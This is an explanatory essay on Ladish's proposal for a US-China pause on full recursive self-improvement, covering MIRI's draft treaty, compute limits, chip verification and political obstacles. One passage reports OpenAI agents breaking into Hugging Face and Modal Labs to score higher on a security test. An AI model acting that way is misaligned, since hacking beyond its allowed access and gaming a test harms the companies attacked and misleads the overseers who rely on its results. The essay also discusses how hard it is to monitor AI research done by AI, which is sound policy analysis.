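Ladish wants the United States and China to agree not to begin full recursive self-improvement yet, and to monitor each other's chips to verify compliance. He has published no treaty text. The proposal grew out of a 2024 proposal for government limits on AI developers.

### From red lines to a deal with China

In April 2024, Ladish told AXRP that the governance of AI so far amounted to "we'll keep an eye on it. And you can't do crimes." He wanted governments to set red lines, meaning AI abilities at which a developer would have to change how it worked, and to have an emergency brake for when somebody crossed one. His clearest example was AI that could build a successor more than twice as good without human help. He wanted developers to stop before reaching that point, secure their systems and make a plan.

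Ladish didn't know exactly where the lines should be. He suggested putting the best researchers in a room to argue it out, including people he disagreed with, such as Yann LeCun. He would have argued there that AI had already reached the point where developers should do things very differently.

Besides testing what a model can do, he wanted to test how well people understand it. Researchers who study the inner workings of models had told him that their tools were too weak even to define what full understanding would mean. He asked them for a bad first measure anyway, a set of questions that anyone who understood the model should be able to answer. This is relevant to how long an agreement would last. He told The Cognitive Revolution in May 2026 that the purpose of buying time was to let these researchers find out how to trust systems that improve themselves.

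Ladish expects most of the intelligence on Earth to run on advanced chips in data centres, so people who want to stay in control of it need to see what the chips are doing. He thinks the United States and China should each know where the other's chips are and roughly what they are running. Companies could keep making products, and he stressed that the world needs AI to help find cures for cancer and other new medicines. He said both countries want to push hard on such uses, and neither wants autonomous systems that undermine human control.

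The word "full" is imprecise. AI already helps to build the next generation of AI, so an agreement would have to specify how much help is too much. Ladish came closest to defining the term with his 2024 red line, but a laboratory could avoid crossing it by keeping a single human involved.

### Why nobody wants to stop first

Ladish said that Anthropic worries that if it doesn't automate AI research, OpenAI will. Countries have the same worry about each other. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all held back, but each gains by going ahead whatever the others do. If the comparison is accurate, monitoring won't be enough, because a company that saw its rivals had stopped would have a chance to win outright, and only a penalty would hold it back.

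Ladish's view of the danger implies an easier problem, because there is no advantage in being first to build something nobody can control. Suppose, for illustration, that a company values a joint halt at 10, going ahead at 4 whatever the others do, and halting while the others go ahead at 0. It should halt if it thinks there is more than a 40% chance that the others will too, and good monitoring could give it that confidence. But if going ahead while the others halt is worth 12, the company should go ahead however sure it is that the others will halt. Ladish's hopes for transparency therefore depend on companies and governments coming to share his view of the risk.

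A government can solve the companies' half of the problem by law, and the American government has shown it can hold companies back. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials' concerns forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Those measures dealt with who could use a finished model. Recursive self-improvement would happen inside a laboratory, so limits on release would not prevent it. No government has authority over both the United States and China, so they would need an agreement that each could check for itself.

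### A draft treaty from another group

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction, has drafted a possible treaty. Ladish is not one of its authors, and it goes much further than anything he proposed in these interviews. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) prepares for a halt lasting decades, whereas Ladish thinks people might plausibly be ready to automate AI research in five or ten years. It would let people keep using existing AI, as Ladish would, and would also permit new systems for narrow purposes such as driving cars.

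The draft measures training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. It bans runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and requires approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. It separately caps further training at 10²³ operations for models that predate the agreement, because many of them have public weights that nobody can withdraw. These limits are strict enough that they would have banned the training of DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models were already above the 10²⁴ line.

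A limit on operations gets weaker as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run of 10²² operations could match today's run of 10²⁴ in a little over four years. They would therefore ban research into more efficient training, better AI chips and ways of spreading a training run over many small sites. Inspectors would interview researchers, keep track of where they worked and sit inside some organisations as auditors. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 such researchers, but they admit that such a drastic step is normally a bad idea. Ladish did not ask for a research ban in May, but without some limit on research, his agreement would weaken in the same way.

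### One data centre under the draft

The draft agreement covers any linked group of more than 16 H100s, the Nvidia chip it uses as its unit of computing power. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If a Chinese company had a data centre with 10,000 of them, China would have to give a joint technical body the site's location and the type, number and serial numbers of its chips within 120 days of the agreement taking effect. China would also have to update the list at least every 90 days. The company would keep its chips but need permission to move any of them, and a broken chip would count as working until the joint body certified its destruction.

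Inspectors would next have to find out what the chips were doing. The company would be allowed to run an existing chatbot for as many customers as it liked. With 2025 methods, training a model requires chips to exchange much more data than running one does, so inspectors could insist on slow connections between the chips. They could also install cameras, measure power use, and rerun some of the jobs the company had declared to see whether the results matched.

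If the company wanted to train a medical model with 10²³ operations, it would first have to submit its code and show its data to the joint body's staff. On-site inspectors from both countries would have to approve the run in writing, though the joint body could set easier terms for medical work. The run could use only methods on an approved list. The company would not be allowed to train a general model with 2 × 10²⁴ operations.

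If a whistleblower reported a second hall full of undeclared chips, the United States could request a challenge inspection, and China would have to open the site within 24 hours of the order. But the order must come from an executive council that acts by consensus, and its first two members are the United States and China, so China could veto the inspection.

The United States would still have its satellites and spies. If it found credible evidence of cheating, the draft would allow "protective actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on the data centre as a last resort. The threat of strikes might deter a small country, but it is hard to imagine either nuclear power bombing the other's data centres, so the real penalty for cheating would probably be that the other side resumed its own AI development. A country that left openly would have to give 12 months' notice and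 surrender or disable its chips. The authors acknowledge that this is hard to enforce, since North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its weapons programme despite sanctions.

### How much could a cheat hide?

Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about a week to reach the approval threshold and two years to reach the ban threshold. The table's other rows scale up their figures, assuming that larger clusters work just as efficiently. The last column gives Scher and colleagues' own judgments.

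| H100 chips | Time to 10²² operations | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Could others find them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Exempt from the register |
| 100 | 28 hours | 4 months | Quite difficult below this size |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Probably |
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours | Yes, very hard to hide |

A cluster of 1,000 chips could break the ban in under two weeks, and nobody knows whether intelligence agencies could find one that size. That violation wouldn't be a catastrophe in itself, because the authors deliberately set the limit below the level they consider dangerous. The same cluster would need more than three years to train a model with a hundred times as many operations. A small secret project could therefore break the rules, but it wouldn't catch up with the frontier unless it also found much better methods.

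New chips would be harder to hide than existing ones. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. A Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could follow chips from the factory to the data centre. But China is building its own supply chain, and inspectors would have more factories to watch as it grows.

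NIPP objects to the whole approach, arguing that arms control works by counting and capping weapons, while AI is a general-purpose technology whose strength depends on chips, factories and talent. Inspectors can't count algorithms the way they count warheads, but the draft counts chips, which NIPP itself names as a source of AI's strength. The objection is much stronger against the ban on research because, as Scher and colleagues concede, a few people with ordinary computers could work on a new method without anyone noticing.

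Verification is also difficult because the same chips serve harmless purposes, so inspectors have to look at the work itself, which may include trade secrets, patients' records or military data. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report by Ben Harack and colleagues at Oxford, outlines a possible solution. Data centres would install simple hardware built only for verification, and the two countries would set up a jointly verified data centre that could run checks on sensitive data without revealing it. Harack and his colleagues are more pessimistic about detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons, where they expect severe political resistance. The kind of agreement Ladish wants could leave out such rules.

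### Is politics really the main obstacle?

Ladish said the best scientists would have to work out how to make the monitoring "fairly trustless", so that neither government has to take the other's word. He expects this to be easier than the politics.

For large training runs, the evidence mostly supports him. An essay in War on the Rocks calls the monitoring of training compute "moderately transparent", because data centres and their power supplies are visible and an agreement could require owners to hand over logs. There are also plenty of precedents for on-site inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors nuclear sites with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, and American slaughterhouses can't operate without a government inspector present. Scher and colleagues believe their plan would have worked technically if governments had adopted it in 2025, but they found that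 the political will was missing.

However, current chips are not secure enough to be monitored remotely. In 2024, researchers estimated that it would take two to five years to develop chips that could report on their own use even when a state was trying to tamper with them. More than a year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress. Until such chips exist, each country would have to admit the other's inspectors to its most valuable data centres. Security staff would hate this, because the labs already struggle to keep spies out.

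A bigger technical problem is detecting recursive self-improvement, which Ladish most wants to prevent. The draft limits the training of new models, but recursive self-improvement also involves existing models doing research. To an inspector, a thousand copies of a model designing its successor might look much like a thousand copies writing software for customers. Scher and colleagues say it is much easier to check that nobody is training a new AI than to check that an existing one isn't doing dangerous work. They could set the harder task aside because, in August 2025, it wasn't obvious that models were capable enough for the research they did to matter much, but that is no longer a safe assumption. They also warned that this kind of monitoring could become impossible if AI kept advancing before an agreement.

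The agreement could avoid this problem by letting AI systems do research but limiting the training runs that put their ideas into practice. A laboratory can't produce a new generation of models without training it, and inspectors can see large training runs. Ladish's agreement would then be more like MIRI's, probably with a higher limit. But the limit would also restrict ordinary products, which he wants to continue, because companies improve those by training new models too.

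Any verification would leave some doubt, and governments would have to decide how much to accept. War on the Rocks cites the 1963 talks on banning nuclear tests, when Washington and Moscow could not agree on how many inspections to allow. Each side's number reflected a political judgment about how much uncertainty was tolerable, rather than advice from seismologists. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to detect without inspectors. A similar compromise on AI might cover only the largest data centres. It would be easy to verify, but a breakthrough in efficient training could make it worthless.

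The political obstacle is at least as serious as Ladish says. NIPP points out that China is behind in the most advanced models and in chips, so it gains if everyone else slows down. Limits on both countries are fairer, but the leader still gives up more, and Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead". The United States would give up less under an agreement that allowed both sides to keep improving their products, which makes Ladish's idea easier to win support for in Washington. China would be promising to stay behind for as long as the limits lasted, unless it got something in return.

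Palisade Research had started on the messaging before Ladish gave the interview. In a December 2025 fundraising appeal, it said it was building a communications team to explain the situation to the public through video and other media, and that it would keep briefing policymakers. Palisade was small for a group trying to change the policy of two superpowers. It hoped to hire two or three people for the communications team and two to four research engineers. It had about seven months of money left, plus an offer from the Survival and Flourishing Fund to match donations up to $1,133,000.

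### What companies and governments have done so far

*Pacing the Frontier*, a letter that AI company employees published on 28 July 2026, takes a position close to Ladish's. It says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone and that the world lacks the tools to slow AI development together, so it asks Washington to help build them. The signatories include Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, according to Willison (2026). Ladish did not work for any of these companies by then.

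Zvi Mowshowitz endorsed the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and pointed out that it does not ask anyone to slow down yet. Fortune called its wording careful and slightly vague. This wording probably helped attract signatures, since people who disagree about when or whether to slow down can still agree that it should be possible. But signing the letter does not commit anyone to the pause on full recursive self-improvement that Ladish wants.

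A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, in which its agents also hacked a second company, Modal Labs, to score higher on a security test. According to Axios, Sam Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its own training, and later that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare. So a company can pause temporarily on its own after a serious enough incident. Amodei's call for a slowdown, later in the year, went further than the letter, but without China's agreement he would limit it to the length of the American lead.

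Some cooperation already takes place below government level. Benjamin Weinstein-Raun of Palisade and people from Chinese organisations contributed to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a statement of research priorities for AI safety. Such contacts could help with the technical side of verification, though researchers can't give each other access to their countries' data centres.

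The governments have moved more slowly. Ferguson's pessimistic verdict on arms control came a month after the May 2026 Beijing summit. The two countries have an official dialogue on AI, but they would need something like the joint guidelines and verification work that the Institute for Progress recommends before they could negotiate limits.
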